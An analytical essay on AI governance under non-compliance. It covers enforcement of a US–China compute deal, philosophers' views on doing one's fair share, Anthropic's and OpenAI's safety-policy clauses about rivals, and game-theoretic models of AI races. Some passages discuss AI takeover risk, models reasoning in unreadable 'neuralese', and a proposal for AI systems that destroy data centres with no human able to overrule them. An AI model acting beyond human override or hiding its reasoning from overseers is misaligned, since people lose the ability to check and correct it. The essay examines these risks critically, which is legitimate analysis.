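
Davidson raised this problem in comments on a draft, and the AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement that lets the United States and China each disable the other's new data centres. If it worked, a collapse of the plan would also disable the data centres that would otherwise make the collapse dangerous.

Davidson doubts that inspectors would always detect a breach quickly enough, or that the other side could then act before the cheat had finished. Even a few days' delay could be too long. But he is most worried that a government able to destroy the data centres would choose not to.

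Under nuclear deterrence, America does not attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. Davidson points out that the same kind of threat works against the plan here. If China cheated, America would hesitate to destroy its data centres because China would then destroy America's.

He asks readers to imagine that the United States has broken the deal and China has to respond. If China enforces the deal, both countries lose their data centres, and Chinese companies and citizens suffer immediately. If China races instead, neither country loses anything at first. Enforcement also would not help China win, because America would keep what it had learned from its head start and China would fall further behind in compute. In the scenario's 2040, China has a bit more than half as much compute as America. Each country also has some compute in storage that the threat cannot reach, in the old proportions,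 so after mutual destruction China would have about a tenth as much as America.

Enforcement is thus rational for a government that fears the intelligence explosion itself, but much less so for one that mainly fears losing. Davidson expects fear of the explosion to fade in some governments as presidents change and the public loses interest. Enforcement would also require each side to destroy most of the other's physical economy, because factories and robots could soon replace destroyed data centres. He notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and thinks the lobbying against destroying most of the economy would be far more intense.

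*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite worry, that somebody would carry out the threat for the wrong reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by setting off the destruction. Beijing might also fear that an unstable American president would do so on a whim. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that shows whether anyone has launched a missile, but experts would disagree about whether a rival's AI project had become dangerous.

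Davidson suggests that as the stakes grow, highly reliable AI systems could be programmed to destroy the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without a human decision. This would solve the problem of a government losing its nerve. It resembles the advice of securitists, who look for steps a government can take now to make its later conduct reliable. But if the evidence of a violation is as ambiguous as the other critic thinks, a system that no human can overrule could destroy much of the world economy by mistake.

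### Software first

Davidson would rather reverse Plan A's rule. Countries would ban new chip factories and stop adding compute, then let AI improve slowly through better software.

He concedes that this has serious drawbacks. Progress through software would probably lead developers sooner to "neuralese", in which an AI reasons in internal codes that people cannot read. Plan A's larger models can reason in ordinary language, which makes them easier to check. Better software is also more likely than better hardware to leak to secret projects, though he thinks that tighter security and software designed to need a lot of compute would help.

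He says he is unsure which route is safer and suspects the AI Futures Project is unsure too. He leans towards software because governments could change their minds. If they found they could not trust models with unreadable reasoning, they could start building data centres again, although that would take time. If they began with data centres and then found the deal was unenforceable, they would have to destroy hugely valuable property, which they would be very reluctant to do.

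I think this is Davidson's strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on his exact figures.

A planner who isn't sure of finishing should first take the steps that are easy to undo, and put off those that are safe only if a deal lasts. This is the same advice as starting with the pollution tax.

Davidson also worries about who would win a renewed race. Plan A lets China nearly catch up in compute and, because developers publish their methods, catch up in software too. If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed than it is today. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably put one dictator in charge of the world. He still believes Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises this one, and he is sympathetic to the plan overall.

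### What a partial Plan A would keep

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, disagrees that Plan A has to be done well or not at all. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the plan robust to partial implementation. He adds that similar proposals would still be good, and that verification and very strong transparency would be enough "to go pretty far".

Greenblatt and Davidson may disagree less than they seem to, because they imagine different parts of Plan A being left out. If a government adopted inspections and transparency without the enormous expansion of compute, there would be less compute to fuel a renewed race. Davidson fears the version in which a government expands compute and lets the inspections lapse. Greenblatt's claim is convincing if the parts that fail are the ambitious later ones, but the data centres make money, so they are the part least likely to be dropped.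 The value of transparency also depends partly on the rest of the plan, if Davidson is right that published research would help China in a renewed race.

A failed plan may also do some good. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down AI development instead, so it "doesn't look completely fatal". Even a deal that lasted only three years would give researchers three more years to work on alignment. Whether that makes up for a faster intelligence explosion afterwards depends on how much they could learn from the AI systems available during the deal.

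### The neighbouring plan

In the cases so far, parts of the plan were lost through weakness or neglect, but a commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that those in charge would remove some on purpose. For any Plan X that deals with the danger from AI and avoids concentrating power, there is a Plan X* that is the same except that it gives the power to whoever carries it out. Governments and companies asked to adopt X would always do better for themselves by adopting X*.

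The commenter's example is privacy. Plan A requires some AI services to run under "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not store what users type. The critic who wrote the original post had already noticed that this rule is easy to drop, since the plan includes elaborate threats to stop governments from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to stop them from reading their citizens' conversations. The commenter asks why China would agree to Plan A when it could agree to Plan A without the privacy rule. He concludes that only a shutdown avoids the problem, unless voters watch their politicians very closely, and he is pessimistic about that.

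One of the scenario's authors replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator. The author also said that Plan A would still work with much more privacy than the scenario allows, and that governments could abandon the safeguards of any rival plan too. In a partly followed shutdown, for example, governments could close the private laboratories and continue the work in secret military ones.

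The commenter's "always" is too strong, because X* has to suit everyone whose cooperation the plan needs. Neither Washington nor Beijing could drop the inspections without losing the ability to monitor the other, so the inspections have powerful defenders, while ordinary users' privacy has fewer. Another commenter suggested that European governments would want AI services that other governments could not read, and would set up joint audits to make sure of it. The critic doubted that foreign citizens would ever benefit.

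Planners should therefore expect a partly followed plan to lose the safeguards that protect outsiders and keep whatever the signatories need from one another. Plan A could strengthen its weaker safeguards by giving some signatory a reason to insist on them.

### How likely the deal must be to hold

Whether to attempt a plan that might break down depends partly on how great the danger is without it. In one of Davidson's two extreme cases, the default path is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, so a faster intelligence explosion cannot make matters much worse. In the other, a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion by default and the risk of extinction is only 10 per cent, so Plan A could create a danger that would not have existed.

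The break-even sum for signing a deal shows how much this matters when its values are chances of safety. Let *h* be the chance that things go safely if the deal holds, *b* the chance if it breaks, and *d* the chance on the default path with no deal. The break-even chance *p* that the deal holds is then

*p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*h* − *b*)

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Pessimist about the default path | Optimist about the default path |
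|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety if the deal holds (*h*) | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Chance of safety if it breaks (*b*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of safety with no deal (*d*) | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Break-even chance that the deal holds | 19% | 85% |

The pessimist and the optimist both believe that a lasting deal is better than no deal and that a broken one is worse. Even so, the pessimist should sign a deal that will probably fail, while the optimist should refuse one that will probably succeed. The AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 52 per cent chance that a deal would get through ten years without collapse or serious impairment, which is more than enough for the pessimist to sign but far too low for the optimist.

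Davidson's objection therefore matters much more to the optimist than to the pessimist. Even if a collapse meant certain catastrophe (*b* = 0), the pessimist's break-even chance would rise only to 28 per cent. Safeguards that raised *b* from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the optimist's break-even chance from 85 to 59 per cent.

The formula treats every deal that holds as equally good, but the neighbouring-plan argument gives reason to doubt this. Suppose a deal that holds will lose its protections against abuse of power, and the pessimist values safety under such a deal half as much as safety without a deal. The 0.9 then counts as 0.45, and the break-even chance rises from 19 to 43 per cent.

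The same arithmetic can compare two versions of the deal. Suppose the pessimist thinks that Davidson's software-first version would give a 0.8 chance of safety if it held and 0.2 if it broke. If both versions were equally likely to hold, the software-first version would be safer than Plan A whenever that likelihood was below 50 per cent. At 52 per cent, the two would be almost equally safe. But Davidson expects a deal with less extra compute to be more stable. If leaving out that compute raised the chance of the deal holding from 52 to 60 per cent, the software-first version would give a 0.56 chance of safety, against 0.52 for Plan A.

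## What an actor should do when others do not do their part

If China broke an AI deal that the United States was keeping, the American government would have to decide what it still owed. An AI company faces a smaller version of this decision when it tests its models carefully and its rivals don't. The company could do more than its part to make up for them, do only its part, or do less because its part no longer achieves much. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using examples of famines and drowning children. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have had to write answers into their safety policies.

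### Fair shares

Suppose ten people ought to relieve a famine, and relieving it costs 100. If all ten help, each pays 10. If only five help, they can pay 20 each and end the famine, or pay 10 each and leave half of it. Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that each of the five still owes only 10. He sees relieving the famine as a project for all ten, so he thinks it unfair to ask those who do their part to do somebody else's too.

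Murphy's principle limits how much each person must sacrifice, but it doesn't settle what the sacrifice should go toward. Suppose the ten were building a sea wall and half of the sections will never be built. A woman who would have spent 10 on her own section now has no reason to build it. She should spend her 10 wherever it does the most good, perhaps on boats. But the principle does not let her give less than 10 just because others give nothing.

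The political theorist David Miller takes a similar view of justice in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011). He holds that justice requires people to do only their fair share, and that those who fail to do theirs remain responsible for the rest. People who have done their share may still have humanitarian reasons to do more.

Peter Singer rejected this kind of reasoning in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He imagined someone who concludes that she owes only £5 because £5 from every well-off person would be enough. Singer replied that £5 would be enough only if the others gave it too, and she knows they won't. Anja Karnein's *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) likewise defends a duty to make up for what others fail to do. People who do their part can fairly complain about those who don't, but the people who need help did nothing to deserve the consequences.

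A rescue case poses the greatest difficulty for Murphy's view. Two children are drowning, and two adults could each save one. One adult walks away. The other saves a child and could easily save the second. Murphy accepts that his principle does not require her to do so, and suggests that we are appalled by the character of someone who would refuse. Few readers find this satisfying. His view is more attractive when making up for others' inaction would require great sacrifice, as it would for one generous person facing all of world poverty.

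### When the lowest wall decides

Murphy and Singer both assume that contributions add up, so that one person's extra 10 can replace another's missing 10. Not every danger works like this. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer describes an island whose citizens each build a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike. If nine citizens build three metres high and the tenth builds one metre, the island has one metre of protection, and it would have no more if the nine doubled the height of their dikes.

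On that island, both positions on the famine are useless as advice about dikes. Extra effort helps only if the nine can put it into the tenth citizen's dike. Murphy's cap still makes sense as a limit on total effort. Each citizen can owe up to the effort she would have owed if everyone had built properly, and she can use it to help or press the tenth citizen to build.

If a single misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, a great deal depends on the least careful developer able to build one. Other harms add up across companies. Criminals who misuse one company's models do damage regardless of what happens at other companies, so a careful company prevents some harm even when its rivals prevent none.

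A careful company that wants to raise the standards of the least careful one can publish its safety methods, help governments write rules, or make carelessness embarrassing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a version of this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

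A deeper difficulty in applying Murphy to AI companies is that he wrote about the duty to help, and most people think the duty not to endanger others works differently. If nine factories poison a river, the tenth still has no right to poison it, even a little. An AI company contributes to safety, but it also creates some of the danger. Its rivals' conduct affects its duties a lot if we think of safety as a joint project, and much less if we think of the risk from its own models as harm it must not do.

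### Two buttons

Someone willing to do whatever has the best results can still go wrong when the results depend on another person's choice. Donald Regan gives an example in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. Each number measures how good the result is for everyone.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
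|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose two actors each choose whether to push, and the outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If we tell each of them to do whatever is best given what the other does, they both follow the advice when both push. But they also both follow it when neither pushes, because pushing alone would turn 6 into 0. So both can follow the advice perfectly and still end up with 6 when they could have had 10.

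We might instead tell each of them to push, because that is the best rule if both follow it. But if Poof won't push, Whiff produces 0 by pushing, when he could have produced 6 by not pushing.

Regan's remedy is for each agent to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to get the best result possible given what everyone else does. Whiff starts out willing to cooperate and checks whether Poof is too. If Poof is willing, they identify the best thing they can do together, which is for both to push. If he isn't, Whiff treats Poof's behaviour as part of the circumstances and makes the best of it. Regan proved that people who follow this principle always achieve the best result open to them as a group. He also proved that no theory can guarantee this if it only tells each person which act to do and ignores how they decide. Much of the book deals with a circularity in the principle, since Whiff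 needs to know that Poof is cooperating, and Poof is deciding whether to cooperate by checking on Whiff.

In practice Whiff will often be unsure whether Poof will push. If *q* is the chance that he does, pushing is worth 10*q* on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *q*), so Whiff should push if *q* is above 37.5 per cent. If checking on Poof raised *q* from 30 to 45 per cent, Whiff should switch from not pushing to pushing, even though Poof would still be more likely not to push.

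Regan's principle is more demanding than Murphy's in the famine case, because it requires the five willing people to pay 20 each if that would do the most good.

Anthropic describes AI development as having roughly these payoffs when it argues against pausing alone. In June 2026, it argued that a pause by a single lab would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. That week, OpenAI said instead that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

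### The murderer at the door

In Regan's button example, only the results of an act bear on whether it is right. But many people think some acts are wrong even when they would do good. Christine Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie: Kant on Dealing with Evil* (1986) considers whether other people's wrongdoing changes that. She starts from Kant's example of a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is in your house. Kant held that you may not lie even to him.

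Korsgaard points out that two of Kant's tests conflict on whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Under one, your rule must still work if everyone follows it. Lying to murderers passes, because the murderer hides his purpose and assumes you don't know it, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. The other requires you to treat people as able to decide for themselves, which rules out all lies, since nobody can consent to being deceived.

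She proposes using the tests at two levels, drawing on Rawls's distinction between ideal and nonideal theory. The stricter test describes how people should treat one another when everyone does right. We should live by it in ordinary circumstances and aim at a world in which everyone can. But when keeping to it would make us tools of someone else's evil, we may depart from it, as long as our actions still pass the looser test. She thinks a theory with only the strict level leaves decent people helpless when others do wrong.

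Korsgaard's defense of lying to a murderer does not by itself justify AI companies in lowering their standards because their rivals are reckless. The lie deceives only the murderer, and it protects his intended victim. A company that releases a risky model because a rival has released one endangers bystanders who have done nothing wrong, so it would need to show that its release also protects them.

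### Anthropic's early promise

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It promised to put stronger safeguards in place before going further if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in some specified way, such as by helping people make biological weapons. The policy grouped the safeguards into numbered "AI Safety Levels". In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

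Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and that eleven others later adopted similar ones. They also trace how Anthropic planned for rivals being less careful. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then also press the American government to act.

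The early policy came close to treating the risk from Anthropic's own models as a harm that Anthropic must not cause, whatever others did. The footnote moved the policy towards treating safety as a joint project.

Anthropic also loosened some of its promises in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below, explaining that capabilities don't come in distinct steps. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* charged that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, as the article later noted, but few people read such documents.

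### What version 3.0 separates

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 and explained the change, in version 3.0, as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

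Anthropic's new policy has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of others and another for what it recommends to the whole industry. The columns differ most at the highest threshold, where AI can greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using the developer's product or stealing the underlying model. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and regular published risk assessments. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

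One of those recommendations shows how noncompliance can make safety more demanding. Anthropic thinks developers should defend their models against the strongest attackers who are outside any credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats.

Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in a post announcing the change. It had hoped that evidence of crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be hard to recognise. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness. The company also cites a report by the RAND research institute, according to which the highest level of security for AI models is "currently not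 possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic replaced some of the old promises with duties to explain itself. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but achievable, and nonbinding. If it thinks industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it has to say how it compared itself with them and what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, must both approve the report.

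### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy describes when Anthropic will do more. It relies on the concept of a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
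| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic promises to be cautious if it leads, which is when acting alone would set it back least. Its promise to match careful competitors resembles Regan's principle, because it will cooperate if the others do. But Regan would have it cooperate with *whoever* is cooperating, and Anthropic promises to delay only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful. Suppose four developers have strong safeguards and a fifth does not. Regan would ask what the four can best do together, given what the fifth is doing. That might be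 a joint delay in some areas, shared security or a common demand for legislation. A mixture of careful and careless competitors is the most likely situation, but the appendix's only promise for it is to copy improvements that are easy to adopt.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the default matters. Williams and Freund observe that under the old policy Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Under the new one it begins with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information the two rules might lead to the same conduct, but when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, only the old rule keeps safeguards high.

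Anthropic has since published four smaller revisions. In April 2026, after readers asked about pausing, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. As of the policy web page's last update on 2 December 2026, the latest revision is version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

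The appendix may now be closer to applying. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Anthropic based this judgment on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The threshold is meant to match the definition of a highly capable model, so Anthropic may be close to meeting one condition for a promised delay. But it would still need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one is careful.

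### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the essays about the fictional company Magma, now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post, he writes that he pushed for the change for about a year and never wanted such policies to make responsible companies slow down while others carried on.

One of Karnofsky's complaints is about the effect of the old promises inside the company. The higher safety levels seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years. Everyone knew that declaring a model over the threshold could do great damage to the company. He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable judgements, but he felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the threshold or that safeguards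 were on track.

He also doubts that a company pausing alone would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution, and nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertainty to last a long time. A company that stopped during it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the company leading a race can most credibly propose a draw.

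Karnofsky denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies would stop if they could trust one another to stop. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In Regan's terms, these developers are not cooperating, and a careful company should do the best it can given their behavior. Karnofsky still thinks that pausing alone could turn out to be right, but he can't say in advance when. A company that promised to pause under certain conditions could therefore be forced to pause when doing so is a mistake.

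If a lone pause would make the world less safe because of what rivals would do, Anthropic has a good reason not to pause. Karnofsky also gives a reason that concerns the company's own conduct. He doesn't believe that any frontier company would significantly slow down alone because of such a policy, so a company loses little by admitting it. As a reason for not pausing, this prediction is no better than Bill's excuse that he dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to do otherwise. It is a better reason for not *promising* to pause, because other people may rely on a promise and suffer when the company breaks it. A company's policy for itself is a commitment as well as advice, so its writers have to consider their own likely failures in a way that an outside adviser need not.

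### GovAI's analysis and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to approve of it on balance. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise to pause and honour it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception, but that would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. The third choice, which they prefer, was to drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency. Losing the promise troubled them less than it did other critics, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would honour it.

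They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but a report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less. A pause might also have moved governments to act, though Karnofsky expects it would have looked like crying wolf. Other companies could copy the weaker promises without the added reports. Anthropic had also let people believe its commitment was firmer than the footnote made it, so some of them now trust its other commitments less.

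Some critics object less to Anthropic's change to its commitments than to what it has done about regulation. If companies can't be safe alone, getting governments to impose rules on everyone is one of the most important things a careful company can do. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less on this than its own argument calls for. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected the company to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky, in the commenter's view, shirked responsibility for getting governments to act.

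Williams and Freund also suggest unconditional promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases especially capable models. Murphy's principle supports this suggestion. Suppose that pausing for a year would set a company back 10 units if everyone pauses and 60 if it pauses alone, because it would lose customers, staff and influence. Murphy would not require the company to bear the loss of 60, but it would still have to give up as much as 10 for whatever does most good while the others race. Its rivals' conduct can therefore justify replacing the pause with a different sacrifice, but isn't by itself a reason to make a smaller one.

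### OpenAI's rival clause

Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

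The clause resembles the footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy. In both, the company starts with its ordinary safeguards and lowers them only when it has evidence about a rival. This is a better default than version 3.0's for a company that can't see what its rivals are doing, and the conditions rule out simply copying the most reckless company.

But the test of overall risk has a weakness if several companies use it. Suppose one reckless developer has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Nine careful ones would each have an independent chance of 2 per cent if they relaxed their safeguards, and none if they didn't. If one of the nine relaxes, the total risk rises from 50 to 51 per cent, and that company could fairly say there was no meaningful increase. If all nine relax for the same reason, the total rises noticeably, to about 58 per cent, even though each company was right about its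 own contribution.

Korsgaard's looser test reveals this problem because it involves considering what would happen if everyone in the same position acted on the rule. Regan would tell the nine careful companies to decide together how to respond to the reckless one. A company could fix the clause by estimating the risk on the assumption that every other careful company will make the same adjustment.

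### A pause that no rule required

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, Anthropic acted alone and paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

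Amodei still calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. For now, he proposes legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and describes Anthropic's own measures as voluntary and unilateral first steps towards following it. One earlier step was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access.

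Anthropic's pause differs from both the 2023 policy and the appendix on competitors, in that Anthropic acted before its rivals did and gave its belief in the proposed rules as the reason. Acting alone may also have hurt it less than the argument for version 3.0 suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, although one day's reaction from investors is a poor measure of what a long pause would cost. Karnofsky had doubted that any company would slow down significantly because of a safety policy. He may still be right, since Anthropic presented the pause as voluntary, not as required by its policy.

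Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei relies too much on good behaviour, asserting with little argument that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job. This assumes full compliance, which is an odd assumption for Amodei's company, since it justifies its policy by pointing to other developers' failures.

### The constitution's account of Anthropic

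Anthropic discusses its own position more openly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution is mostly about the character and values the company wants the models to have, but Anthropic also writes there that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. It describes its strategy as a bet that it is better to take part in AI development and try to shape it than to abstain.

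Anthropic says that a "non-ideal environment" shapes its efforts to do right by Claude and by the world, and gives competition, limited time and resources, and immature science as examples. These correspond closely to Rawls's two conditions, since competition concerns what other people do and the rest concern how favourable the circumstances are. Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions regardless, but acknowledges that it is not creating Claude as "an idealized actor would in an idealized world" and that this could have serious drawbacks for Claude.

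Taking responsibility regardless fits Korsgaard's two-level view, in which someone who departs from the ideal for a good reason should still recognise it as a departure and keep trying to make it unnecessary. It also limits how far a company can use bad conditions as an excuse, because companies help create those conditions by competing. Anthropic is one of the competitors that make the environment nonideal for OpenAI and Google, and they could write the same passage about Anthropic. If every developer regards itself as the careful actor and the others as part of its circumstances, each can have a good reason for going ahead, and none will ask how much of the pressure it creates.

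## Does one careful actor make a race safer?

A company that keeps building AI because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first is making a factual claim that the world would be no safer, and possibly less safe, if the company alone slowed down. People who urge the company to stop usually disagree, often because they expect its rivals to respond differently. Researchers have built simple models of races to work out what follows from each expectation.

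### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

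Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and if it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

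Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Both choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *εse*/*μ* on average. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now riskier by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/2. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

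*s* = *μ* / 2*e*

If *μ* is at least 2*e*, both teams take full precautions. If *μ* and *e* both equal 1, each team takes half precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The answer depends on how much the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), so the least capable teams take the fewest precautions. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions, the other team would gain by reducing its own enough to overtake it.

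The formulas for these cases give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams and extra enmity usually increase the danger. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors are also dangerous. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

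Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that knowledge of teams' capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks, whereas a team without that knowledge has no reason to think it is behind.

### One team that never cuts corners

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team pursues its own interests, but their model also shows what happens when one team takes full precautions regardless. In a race between two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the result depends on the other team.

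| What the rival does | Chance of disaster if our team takes half precautions | Chance of disaster if our team takes full precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses whatever is best for itself | 50% | 12% |
| Takes half precautions whatever happens | 50% | 44% |
| Takes no precautions whatever happens | 94% | 100% |

The race becomes much safer if the rival adapts. The careful team is now slow, so the rival raises its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82 and still wins two races in three. The careful team also gets more of what it wants, because it ends up with a working AI of its own in 33 per cent of races, up from 25 per cent.

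But the rival has to believe that the careful team will stay careful. Once the rival has relaxed, the careful team could do better by cutting its safety to about 0.7, and a rival that expected this would relax less. A promise that the team could quietly drop would therefore achieve less than one it could not.

Against a rival that takes no precautions and never changes, full precautions are useless, because the careful team always loses. It does slightly more good by accepting some risk, which gives it a chance of winning. The argument for cutting corners to stay ahead is therefore strongest when the rival is both reckless and indifferent to what others do. If the rival takes some precautions or responds to what others do, the careful team's precautions lower the risk, partly by making it more likely to lose.

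### Leaders and followers

The teams in this model choose once and never see how the others respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further past the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

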